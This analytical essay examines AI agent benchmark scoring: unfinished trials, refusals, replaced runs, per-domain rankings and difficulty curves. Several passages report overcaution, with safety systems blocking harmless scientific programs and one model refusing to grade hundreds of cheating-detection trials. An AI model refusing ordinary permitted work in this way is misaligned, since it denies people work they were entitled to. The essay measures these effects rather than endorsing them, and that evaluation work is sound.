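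In 325 trials, the agent ran out of time or steps before declaring that it had finished. It had repaired the system in eight of them, and the other 317 counted as failures. Such failures made up 36.3% of Muse Spark 1.3's total and 31.8% of GPT-6 Astra's, but only 5.3% of Claude Fable 5.1's. The table shows them as shares of all trials and gives the success rate when they are excluded.

| Model | Success rate | Unfinished failures, share of all trials | Success rate without them |
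|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 13% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 6% | 57.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 3% | 45.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 16% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 10% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | 6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% | 4% | 29.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.3% | 5% | 27.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.6% | 27% | 35.1% |

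Excluding the unfinished trials would move GPT-6 Sol above Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 above GPT-5.6 Sol, and Muse Spark 1.3 from last place to seventh. The top two models would keep their places. With only 20 tasks, the success rates are uncertain by ten points or more either way, so the swaps between neighbours matter less than Muse Spark's rise.

Fu and colleagues describe the two GPT-6 models as running out of time, but say that Muse Spark 1.3 was "starved by its provider". For the GPT-6 models, the one-hour limit was part of the task, and there is no good reason to remove the trials that exceeded it. For Muse Spark, a rerun with a faster connection could show whether the model was slow to solve the tasks or had been waiting for responses. Until then, its last place reflects the model and that provider together. Excluding only Muse Spark's unfinished trials would also put it seventh.

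Claude Sonnet 5 hit output-limit errors on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with the setting for longer outputs switched off. The model seems at least partly responsible because it used so many tokens, but the evaluators chose the limit. Scoring these trials as failures is correct for the configuration tested, but a claim about what Sonnet 5 can do would need a run with the setting on.

### Refusals and fallback models

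Many legitimate engineering tasks resemble cyberattacks, so safety systems sometimes block them. Fu and colleagues retried each refused trial up to three times and counted it as a failure if the model still refused. This treats occasional refusals as noise and persistent ones as a property of the model. If a model refused half of all attempts at random, about 6% of trials (0.5⁴) would end in refusal after three retries, while a user who did not retry would be refused half the time.

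On version 1.1 of Accelerate Bench, Anthropic's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs after flagging harmless scientific programs as related to cybersecurity or biology. The harness, Claude Code, normally sends a flagged request to an older Claude model and continues. Liu and colleagues had routed every request to the model under test, so this fallback could not work. They scored all three runs as zero.

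This matters for the comparison with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which leads the benchmark and finished all its runs. Scores are the average share of running time saved.

| Treatment of the three stopped runs | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as zero | 59.4% | 67.4% | 8.0 points |
| Leave the three tasks out for both models | 65.6% | about 68.0% | about 2.4 points |
| Use Sonnet 5.5's results as a stand-in for the fallback | 65.2% | 67.4% | 2.2 points |
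| Give Opus 5.5 the highest possible scores | 68.8% | 67.4% | −1.4 points |

Most of Sonnet's lead comes from the three refusals. Sonnet stays ahead under every treatment except the last, which is an upper bound and very unlikely. Opus 5.5 stays far ahead of the next model, GPT-6.1 Sol (49.2%), so it places at least second however the refusals are counted.

Other evaluators allow the fallback. Liu and colleagues report that Artificial Analysis counts a task completed by a fallback model as a success. Vals AI publishes two scores for Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, one that counts the fallback's successes and one that counts those tasks as failures. A score that includes the fallback is more relevant to a company that will use the product as sold. But it measures two models together, so it can't show that the newer model completed the tasks itself.

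Refusals can also affect grading. Fu and colleagues asked four language models to judge whether agents had tried to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to judge 696 of the 3,000 trials, while Gemini 3.8 Flash refused none. To compare the judges on the same trials, the researchers used only the 2,272 that all four had scored, but these may have been less suspicious than the ones left out.

### How many trials evaluators leave out or replace

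Analyses sometimes exclude a large share of trials. In their study of why agents fail on Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues kept only trials that ended in a pass, a wrong answer or a timeout. This removed roughly 27% of the original trials, including those stopped by login errors, provider interruptions or container crashes. If an agent lost 27% of its trials and succeeded in 70% of the rest, its success rate could have been anywhere from 51% to 78% if none had been cut short. The 27% is for all agents combined, and any effect on their ranking depends on how evenly the losses were spread among them.

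When an agent timed out, Buchanan and colleagues still ran the tests on whatever it had left behind, and 11.8% of these trials passed. An agent may have finished the work but still be checking it when time runs out. Scoring every timeout as a failure would penalise such agents even though the user would have a working result.

Liu and colleagues replaced interrupted runs. Version 1.0 of Accelerate Bench required 768 scored runs, with eight agents each attempting 32 tasks three times. Of the 1,195 runs the researchers account for, they discarded 29%: 215 because the connection to the model kept failing, 126 because of cancelled or broken infrastructure, and eight because of unclear errors or faults in the grading. Most of the other unscored runs were valid but surplus.

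An evaluator who could replace runs after seeing their results could discard the bad ones. Liu and colleagues guard against this by choosing runs only by completion time and status, not by score. In version 1.1, they fix the replacement in advance and use its result whatever it is. Wrong output, memory overruns, excessive output and timeouts count against the agent and do not qualify for a rerun.

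Reruns can still give some agents an advantage. In version 1.0, some replacements continued the interrupted session with a new eight-hour limit. In an earlier set of 842 runs, 91 were continuations, and ten of these took more than eight hours including the original session. Half of Kimi K3's 32 scored runs were continuations. Most continuations probably gained little, since the median combined time was under three hours, but starting again from scratch avoids the problem.

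*CRM-Agent-Bench* reports its scored coverage, the share of planned trials that received a score, so readers can judge the effect of excluding trials. The success rate over all planned trials could fall anywhere in a range whose width is one minus the coverage. Reruns can raise coverage without showing how many runs failed. Accelerate Bench has a score for every agent and task, so its final coverage is 100%, but more than a quarter of its runs failed for reasons unrelated to the agent. The number of replaced runs is therefore as important as the final coverage.

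Excluding a few runs is often harmless, and the bounds can show this. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) compared Fo, their company's assistant, with an open-source assistant and three models in a basic harness. Each system attempted 104 errands, such as booking a table, three times. They left out runs whose grading was inconclusive, so the number of runs differs slightly between systems. One model has 313 runs instead of the expected 312, so at least one errand must have had an extra run.

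Fo completed 220 of its 309 graded runs, or 71.2%. Counting its three inconclusive runs as failures would lower that to 70.5%, still above the 64.2% of Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the basic harness. The treatment of inconclusive runs therefore cannot explain Fo's lead, but the choice of errands might, because Olieslagers and colleagues report that the 95% interval for the difference between the two systems includes zero.

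## Breaking the score down by domain

The overall success rate averages over different kinds of work, no matter how an evaluator counts unfinished trials. A breakdown by domain can show that the model with the highest overall rate isn't the best one for a particular job. But it also replaces one comparison with many, each based on fewer tasks, so some of the reversals in ranking are due to chance.

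*CRM-Agent-Bench*, which researchers at Salesforce released in October 2026, gives separate scores for sixteen models in nine domains, all in the same harness. CRM stands for customer relationship management, the software companies use to track customers, orders and complaints.

### How CRM-Agent-Bench grades its 555 tasks

In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model and works on the records of an invented company. The conversation can last up to 30 turns and 20 minutes. After each customer message, the harness has the tested model choose one of several specialist roles, such as transfers or checkout, and then shows it only the tools for that role.

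A task can include six kinds of checks:

- which tools the agent must use
- the details it must pass to them
- the order of the steps
- what the reply must tell the customer
- what the company's records must look like at the end
- what the agent must not do or change

Most tasks use only some of these checks, but the agent must pass every one that a task includes. A language model judges the reply, and ordinary code runs the other checks.

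In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to take a $15.50 payment, send a receipt, award loyalty points and log the sale. It did all four in the right order and correctly told the customer about the 155 points. When the customer pressed for more details, it repeated all four steps. The account ended up with 310 points, and the trial failed only the check of the records. For the four models analysed this way, grading only the reply would have raised the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

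The table gives the number of tasks solved in the first round, which is the official leaderboard.

| Domain | Tasks | Average of 16 models | Highest score | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Muse Glimmer 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 125 | 56.4% | 85 (Muse Glimmer 30B) | 79 | 85 |
| Retail | 95 | 82.0% | 87 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 87 | 68 |
| Travel | 93 | 77.2% | 78 (Inkling Small) | 76 | 72 |
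| Payments | 73 | 87.1% | 70 (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4 Nano) | 69 | 62 |
| IT service | 66 | 84.7% | 63 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 59 | 59 |
| Onboarding | 41 | 90.2% | 39 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 37 | 35 |
| Field service | 23 | 88.0% | 23 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol) | 21 | 21 |
| Marketing | 21 | 87.5% | 21 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5) | 19 | 19 |
| Sales | 18 | 85.8% | 18 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 17 | 16 |
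| All | 555 | 77.6% | 464 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 464 | 437 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest overall success rate, 83.6%, and came first in both repeat rounds. But retail is the only domain where it is the sole leader. Muse Glimmer 30B, an open-weight model, is twelfth overall but first in customer support, the largest and hardest domain.

GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning tie at the bottom of the ranking, with 357 tasks solved each, or 64.32%. GPT-4.1 Nano solves seven more tasks in retail and five more in marketing, while Nemotron solves twelve more in customer support. Their order therefore depends on how much weight each domain gets. If all nine domains count equally, GPT-4.1 Nano leads by 2.8 points.

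### How far the weights must move

Customer support accounts for 125 of the 555 tasks in CRM-Agent-Bench, or 22.5%. The tasks were adapted from five existing applications and a public collection of workflows, so this share doesn't represent any particular company's workload. A company with more support work might wonder whether to choose Muse over Gemini.

Gemini leads Muse by 27 tasks overall. It trails by 6 of 125 in customer support (4.8 points) and leads by 33 of 430 in the other eight domains together (7.67 points). If customer support has weight w and the other domains keep their proportions, the two models tie when

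7.67 (1 − w) = 4.8 w

which gives w = 0.615. Customer support would have to rise from 22.5% to about 61.5% of the work before Muse came out ahead.

Taking weight from all the other domains in proportion is not the quickest way to reverse the order. Huang's distance, called the sign-flip distance from here on, measures the smallest change that does so. If g_d is the leader's gap over its rival in domain d, the distance is the smallest possible value of

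Σ |v_d − w_d|, subject to Σ v_d g_d ≤ 0

where w_d are the original weights and v_d the new ones, which also add up to 1. To find it, take weight from the domain where the leader's gap is largest and give it to the domain where the rival does best. If the first domain runs out of weight, continue with the next largest gap.

The smallest shift in weight that eliminates Gemini's lead over Muse starts with retail, where Gemini leads by 20 points. Moving all of retail's weight (17.1% of the total) to customer support reduces Gemini's overall lead from 4.86 points to 0.62. Moving another 4.3% of the total weight from payments, which has the next largest gap at 9.6 points, eliminates the rest. Together these moves shift 21.4% of the weight, which is a distance of 0.43 because the weight is counted once when removed and again when added. The proportional change shifts 39.0% of the weight, a distance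 of 0.78.

The smaller figure describes a company with no retail work and 44% customer support. This worst case is useful mainly for showing that no smaller change could reverse the order. Both figures depend on Muse's measured lead in customer support. If that lead were three tasks instead of six, the proportional change would have to raise customer support to 76% of the work to reverse the order. If Gemini matched or beat Muse there, no weighting would put Muse ahead.

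Giving every domain the same weight changes the ranking little, even though the 18 sales tasks then count as much as the 125 support tasks. The new order of the sixteen models has a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the official one, and no model moves more than two places. Gemini stays first, but it leads Claude Sonnet 4.6, which moves up to second, by only 0.3 points.

Overall rankings can be stable even when rankings within domains are not. *LivingArena* (2026) is not an agent benchmark but has models question one another. It compared a tournament with free choice of subject to six tournaments that were each limited to one subject. The rankings in single subjects varied substantially, but averaging the six equally gave almost the same order as free choice (rho = 0.976).

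### A changing gap and a reversal

Gemini's lead over Muse could depend on the domain without Muse being better at customer support, so the table has a separate test for each claim. Both tests treat the two models' results as independent, which probably makes the standard errors too large.

| Quantity | Estimate (points) | Standard error | Estimate divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's lead in retail | 20.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
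| Gemini's lead in customer support | −4.8 | 6.0 | −0.8 |
| Difference between the two leads | 24.8 | 8.1 | 3.1 |

Muse's six-task lead in customer support could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a 16.6-point lead for Muse to a 7.0-point lead for Gemini. Accounting for the tendency of the same tasks to be hard for both models would narrow this interval, but by Wang's rule the lead would still be only 1.1 standard errors.

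The gap between Gemini and Muse differs between retail and customer support by about three standard errors. Such a difference can be clear even when a reversal in the ranking is not. If Gemini's true lead were 20 points in retail and 3 points in customer support, the gap would change by 17 points, but Gemini would be ahead in both domains. A reversal is clear only if one gap is clearly above zero and the other is clearly below it. A company that does mainly support work may only need to know that the gap changes, because this implies that Gemini's large retail lead is a poor guide and that price or speed could settle the choice.

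A difference of three standard errors would be strong evidence if the comparison had been chosen in advance, but this one was picked from the table because it was striking. Sixteen models form 120 pairs and nine domains form 36 pairs, which makes 4,320 such comparisons. Luck alone produces a difference of at least 3.1 standard errors about 0.2% of the time, so around ten of these comparisons would reach that size even if no model had particular strengths in any domain. Shared difficulty would make the number smaller.

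Testing all nine domains together avoids having to pick two of them. The test measures how far each domain's gap is from the average gap, relative to its standard error. For Gemini and Muse, the squared deviations add up to 12.7, and luck would produce a total at least that large about 12% of the time. If shared difficulty halves the variance of each gap, as Wang's rule implies, that probability falls to about 0.1%. Telling whether the gap really changes between domains therefore requires task-by-task results, which show how often the two models fail the same tasks. The test also doesn't correct for picking Muse out of fifteen possible rivals.

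New data would correct for that. Gemini and Muse were chosen from the first round, so domain scores from the other two rounds would be a fair check for luck in the runs. New support and retail tasks would also check for luck in the choice of tasks.

The same caution applies to *AGORA* (2026), a test of reasoning over workplace documents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 8.8 points below GPT-5.5 overall but above it on business documents, GPT-5.5's weakest domain. When a comparison singles out the leader's worst domain, any reversal it finds will be partly due to the leader's bad luck there.

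### Domain leaders that luck produces

In a small domain, a single task can decide who leads. Each of the 18 sales tasks is worth 5.6 points. Suppose all sixteen models had the same true success rate in sales, equal to the observed average of about 86%. One model would solve all 18 tasks with a probability of 0.86¹⁸, or 6.6%. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one of sixteen did so would be

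1 − (1 − 0.066)¹⁶ = 67%

GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score in sales, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each missed one task. Sol's score is therefore close to what one would expect if the models did not differ in ability.

Even in a large domain, the highest of many scores is usually partly lucky. The thirteen models with the best overall scores average 75.5 successes in customer support. If they were equally good at it and their results were unrelated, luck alone would raise the highest score to about 85 on average, and Muse scored 85. Allowing for some tasks being harder for all the models, that figure falls to about 82. Muse may have a real advantage in customer support, but its first place is weak evidence of one, and Claude Opus 5 is only three tasks behind.

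The other sole leaders have similarly small margins. Gemini leads retail by three tasks, Inkling Small leads travel by two, and GPT-5.6 Luna leads IT service by one. Leads this small are not a good reason to choose a model for a domain.

Finding different leaders in different domains is, by itself, weak evidence that the models have different strengths. *OmniaBench* (2026) compares four models in ten domains and reports "pronounced rank reversals", with GLM-5.2 best in shopping, Claude Opus 4.7 in productivity and Qwen3.7-Max in IT. Four equally good models would also produce several leaders, because the chance of one of them winning all ten domains is only 4 × (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in 262,000.

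Similarly, no agent leads outright in every domain of *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a test of agents on websites. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 tie overall at 62.3%. Codex leads 81.8% to 72.7% in communication. The published percentages imply that this domain has 44 tasks, so the lead is only four tasks.

### A reversal with better evidence

Thinkingbox-Bench, the business-workflow benchmark from *One Success Isn't Reliability*, bases its domain scores on 20 trials per task. Repeating each task removes most of the luck in the runs, but each domain still has only about 100 tasks. The top two models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, nearly tie overall.

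| Domain | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | Opus's lead (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.71% | 76.33% | 4.38 | 5.1 |
| Car insurance | 65.80% | 62.65% | 3.15 | 5.6 |
| Hotel booking | 49.95% | 68.12% | −18.17 | 5.6 |
| Bank IT support | 70.62% | 65.34% | 5.28 | 5.2 |
| Consulting IT and HR | 66.19% | 54.60% | 11.59 | 5.9 |
| All | 66.50% | 65.36% | 1.14 | 2.5 |

GPT-5.4 leads in booking by 3.3 standard errors, while Opus leads in the other four domains combined by 6.1 points, or 2.2 standard errors. Chance alone would rarely produce either gap, so the reversal looks real. There were also fewer comparisons in which to find a reversal by chance. The two models rank first and second, which makes them the natural pair to compare, so only the choice among five domains remained. Multiplying the probability of a 3.3-standard-error result by five to account for that choice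 still gives less than 1%.

The reversal also matters more to a buyer here. With the other domains kept in proportion, GPT-5.4 takes the lead once booking rises from 20.5% to 25.2% of the work. The smallest change that reverses the ranking moves 3.8% of the total weight from consulting to booking, a sign-flip distance of 0.08, compared with 0.43 for Gemini and Muse.

GPT-5.4 mini plays the customer and, in some tasks, also judges the final reply, which could favor its relative GPT-5.4. The judging can't explain the whole booking gap, because it affects only 15 of the 104 booking tasks and so accounts for at most 14.4 points. It also affects 15 bank tasks, where Opus leads. The simulated customer might suit GPT-5.4 better, but it appears in every domain, so it could explain the booking gap only if it helped GPT-5.4 more in booking than elsewhere.

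### Newer models on business data

*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 210 tasks at a simulated food delivery company. The agent searches a database of 235 tables and then acts, for instance by filing a forecast or banning fraudulent accounts. Because the company is simulated, the grader can calculate the effects of each action, such as how much fraud a ban would have prevented. The table shows the average scores of the four strongest models, where the maximum is 100.

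| Domain | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 35.3 | 39.5 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Fraud | 66.1 | 48.0 | 62.5 | 47.6 |
| Finance | 90.0 | 85.8 | 75.6 | 87.1 |
| Dashboards | 84.6 | 71.0 | 54.1 | 63.4 |
| Compliance | 81.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 82.8 |
| All | 59.5 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 49.5 |

Opus 5.5 leads overall and in three of the five domains. It trails the leader by only about 4 points in forecasting and 5 in compliance. Compliance probably has very few tasks, because three of the fourteen models share a score of exactly 85.7, or six sevenths. Opus 5.5's losses in these two domains could easily be luck.

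The fraud scores show a more convincing pattern. Both Claude models score at least 14 points above both GPT models, although Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tie overall. Because the gap appears in two models from each company, it is less likely to be one model's luck and could come from something each company's models share, such as training data. However, all four models attempted the same fraud tasks, so the gap might be narrower on different tasks.

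There is also less independent evidence than the number of tasks suggests, because many Argo-Bench tasks are differently worded versions of the same scenario. Tomitsuka and colleagues therefore calculate their confidence intervals from the 146 underlying scenarios. The intervals don't account for random variation between runs, because each model ran only once at each setting.

One misunderstanding can affect a whole family of tasks. In one family, the agent has to cut $9.6 million from couriers' bonuses, which the company pays to avoid more expensive surge pay at busy times. Without hints, GPT-6 Astra cut the bonuses that bought the fewest hours of work, which would have lost the company money, and it scored 0. Opus 5.5 identified the link to surge pay and scored 99. Adding hints that explained the purpose of the bonuses and mentioned a useful experiment in the data raised the average score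 across all models and settings from 18.5 to 61.7. So part of what looks like skill in a domain may be the ability to guess the purpose of an ambiguous request.

### What could cause the differences

A feature that makes a domain hard, like a harness, can change the order of two models only if it affects one more than the other. In *NatureBench* (2026), where coding agents try to match published scientific results, largely the same domains are hardest for all ten agents. Each agent's ordering of the six scientific domains by difficulty has a rank correlation of between 0.71 and 1.00 with the overall ordering.

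A large toolset is one likely reason a domain is hard. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as customer-service agents. Restaurant tasks were by far the hardest of the eleven single-domain settings, with an average pass@3 of 3.5%. Winata and colleagues suggest this is because the restaurant domain has 15 tools, far more than any other.

The CRM-Agent-Bench results fit this explanation. Customer support has the most tools, 25, and across the nine domains the number of tools has a rank correlation of 0.85 with difficulty. But the number of specialist roles has the same correlation. The harness makes the model choose a role after every customer message, and customer support has eleven roles while onboarding has two, so the model has more ways to choose wrongly in customer support. A harness without this step could produce different scores by domain.

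In CRM-Agent-Bench, 165 tasks forbid some action or change, and the average success rate on them is 66.8%, against 82.1% on the rest. Agents broke a prohibition in only 8.8% of trials on these tasks, and most failures came from not completing the permitted work. Prohibitions also do not explain Muse's first place in customer support, since Gemini solves 120 of the 165 restricted tasks and Muse solves 115.

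The length of the policy doesn't explain Opus 5's weakness in hotel booking either. The booking policy in Thinkingbox-Bench is the longest, at 3,684 words, but the bank's is almost as long, and Opus 5 beats GPT-5.4 on the bank tasks. The number of actions a task needs could matter more. Booking tasks need the most, 8.8 on average, compared with 6.7 for the bank and 4.4 for retail. The format of the tool calls is an unlikely cause because it is the same in all five domains, so a model that struggled with it should do worse in all of them.

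Training can change how a model's scores vary by domain. The Thinkingbox team trained Qwen3.8-27B further on 187 similar tasks that were not in the benchmark, which helped most in bank IT support and least in retail. On the bank tasks, the model went from 13 points behind GPT-6 Astra to 1.5 points ahead, which is effectively a tie. It still trailed in retail.

The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B showed the opposite pattern after a lighter form of training, gaining 22 points in retail and only 1.2 in bank support. The team selected practice tasks that each model could already solve some of the time. Qwen3.5-9B solved about 1% of the bank tasks before training, so this selection probably left it with few bank tasks to learn from.

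## Comparing models on easy and hard tasks

Tasks also vary in difficulty, and one model may lead on the easy ones while another leads on the hard ones. The models' overall ranking then depends on how many easy and hard tasks the benchmark contains. Evaluators need a measure of difficulty to look for such a reversal, and a poor measure can produce false ones.

### Labels, human time and pass rates

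The simplest measure of difficulty is a label assigned by the task writers. *CRM-Agent-Bench* labels 199 tasks easy, 208 medium and 148 hard. These labels don't depend on any model's results, but they predict success only loosely. The sixteen models average 83% on easy tasks, 76% on medium and 71% on hard. That 12-point drop is smaller than the 21-point gap between customer support and the next-hardest domain.

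Benchmark builders can also set the difficulty themselves. In *LoCoBench-Agent*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this for coding tasks by enlarging the code base from 10,000 to a million tokens. They found agents remarkably robust to long contexts, so a larger code base may not make a task much harder for them.

A third measure is how long the task takes a person. METR, a research nonprofit, pays professionals to attempt its software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had too few valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. They also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for language models. Human time can be a worse guide outside software; they cite earlier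 work that found it only weakly related to success on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Models' pass rates measure how hard a task is for models directly, but grading difficulty this way can be circular if the pass rates include the models being compared. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve a random half of 100 tasks. If an evaluator defines "hard" as the 50 tasks that A failed, A scores 0% on hard tasks and 100% on easy ones, while B scores about 50% on both, so the ranking reverses by chance. Averaging over many models reduces this effect, and leaving out the two models being compared removes most of it. Some bias can remain if the other models come from A's family and fail the same tasks.

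Screening tasks with models has a similar effect. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept a task only if GPT-5.6 Sol could solve it when given the reference solution and at least one weaker model failed it without the solution. Sol was also one of the models they ranked. The screening therefore removed tasks that Sol could not solve even with help, but kept tasks that its rivals could not solve.

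### When two curves cross

The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, gives each language model a single ability and each task a single difficulty. The chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

which is the same as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The left side is called the log odds. Subtracting one model's log odds from another's cancels the difficulty, so the gap between the two models is the same on every task. The model with more ability is therefore more likely to succeed on every task, and it can rank lower on a mix of easy and hard tasks only by luck.

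For the order to change with difficulty, the models must differ in something else. One possibility is that each has its own slope, which determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get harder:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose model A has ability 1.0 and slope 1, and model B has ability 0.8 and slope 2. They are equally likely to solve a task of difficulty d when 1.0 − d = 2(0.8 − d), which gives d = 0.6. The last column shows B with a slope of 1, as in the Rasch model.

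| Difficulty | A (slope 1) | B (slope 2) | B with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 97% | 86% |
| 0 | 73% | 83% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 2 | 27% | 8% | 23% |

When B has its own slope, it leads by 9 points on the easiest tasks and trails by 19 on the hardest. If the models share a slope, B trails at every difficulty, by 2 to 5 points. So a percentage-point gap that changes with difficulty isn't evidence that the models' curves cross. To detect a crossing, the evaluator has to compare log odds or check whether the lead reverses.

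The curves can also cross when hard tasks require a skill that easy ones don't, because a model that lacks it falls behind only on the hard tasks. Speed can have this effect under a time limit, since timeouts happen mainly on longer tasks.

### How much sixteen models lose on hard tasks

In the first round of CRM-Agent-Bench, every model did worse on hard tasks than on easy ones, by 5.37 points (Claude Sonnet 5) to 27.39 points (GPT-4.1 Nano). The table shows five of the sixteen models, with the drop in log odds calculated from the published counts.

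| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Drop (points) | Drop (log odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.4% | 81.7% | 79.7% | 8.7 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 80.8% | 74.3% | 12.6 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 79.8% | 79.1% | 5.4 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 77.4% | 62.0% | 50.0% | 27.4 | 1.23 |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 71.9% | 63.0% | 60.8% | 11.0 | 0.50 |

Part of this range would appear even if a single ability determined success. The average drop across the sixteen models is 0.69 in log odds. A drop of that size lowers one model's success rate from 88% to 79% and a weaker model's from 77% to 63%.

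The rest of the range could be luck. Each drop in log odds has a standard error of 0.23 to 0.30. If the models' results are independent, luck would produce at least this much variation between the sixteen drops about 60% of the time. If shared difficulty halves the variance, it would do so about 4% of the time. As with the domain scores, we can't tell which is closer to the truth from the published totals without task-by-task results.

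Gemini leads at all three difficulty levels. The order of the other models changes from level to level, but mostly among models with close scores. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tie overall with 451 successes each. On hard tasks, Sonnet ranks second and Sol ninth, although Sonnet completes only seven more tasks than Sol.

The most noticeable reversal is near the bottom of the ranking, where GPT-4.1 Nano solves more easy tasks than Nemotron Super (154 to 143) but fewer hard ones (74 to 90). Their drops from easy to hard tasks differ by 2.2 standard errors, but chance alone would produce about three differences of that size among the 120 pairs of models. Domain could also contribute, because GPT-4.1 Nano solves only 32% of customer support tasks and would drop steeply if many of the hard tasks come from that domain.

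### One slope for every model

Stanford's measurement database includes a Rasch model of 5,785 results from seven systems on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with an extra term for the test conditions. The model was fitted to 80% of the results and tested on the remaining 20%. For a randomly drawn pair of one success and one failure from the test set, the model gives the success the higher predicted chance 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for the results used in the fit is only slightly higher, at 90.0%.

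One ability per system and one difficulty per task therefore predict most outcomes well. But tasks on Terminal-Bench vary so much in difficulty that knowing which ones are hard is enough to give good predictions, even if some systems' curves cross. A proper test for crossing compares the Rasch fit with one that gives each system its own slope.

Nguyen and Fithian fitted curves relating success to task difficulty for 26 language models on METR's 228 tasks, using the time a human takes as the measure of difficulty. They compared curves that share one slope across all the models with curves that have a separate slope for each model. They fitted both kinds on some families of related tasks and used them to predict results on the others. The shared slope predicted better on eleven of twelve scoring measures.

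This is the best evidence that curves rarely cross in a way that matters. If slopes differed a lot, separate slopes should have predicted new tasks better. Small differences could still exist, because the noise from estimating 26 slopes can outweigh the benefit of separating them.

Even when models share a slope, the better model may not be ahead on every task. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated trials at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while the time the task takes people and the model's ability would alone predict about 60%. Tasks of the same length must therefore differ in other ways, and some may suit particular models. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

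### METR's order at 50% and 80% success

METR summarises each model by its time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It is not how long the model can work. METR fits a curve for each model,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability and β is its slope. Reading the curve at 50% and at 80% gives two horizons, whose ratio depends only on the slope:

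50% horizon / 80% horizon = 2^(1.386/β)

If all models had the same slope, they would all have the same ratio, and both horizons would rank them identically. So if two models change order at 80%, their fitted curves cross. The table uses METR's data as given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, with 95% intervals in brackets. The ratios are calculated from the horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (minutes) | Ratio |
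|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | 186 (96–402) | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 (27–170) | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) | 90 (52–159) | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 (32–132) | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 54 (24–109) | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 (21–105) | 6.0 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini are the only pair whose order changes between the 50% and 80% success horizons. Opus has almost twice Gemini's horizon at 50% but a shorter one at 80%. Their fitted curves cross at a task length of about 2 hours 16 minutes, where both models succeed 73% of the time. On a 15-minute task, the curves give success rates of 96% for Gemini and 91% for Opus. On an 8-hour task, they give 56% for Opus and 45% for Gemini.

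The reversal is probably not real. The two models' intervals overlap widely at both levels. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, a shared slope predicted new tasks better, and with a shared slope the ranking could not reverse. A similar swap appeared in 2025, according to figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Grok 4 had a longer 50% horizon than o3 (110 minutes to 92), while o3 was tied for the longest 80% horizon at the time, 20 minutes.

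The horizons also depend on how METR fits the curves and scores the trials. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post that fits other statistical models to the same data, argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

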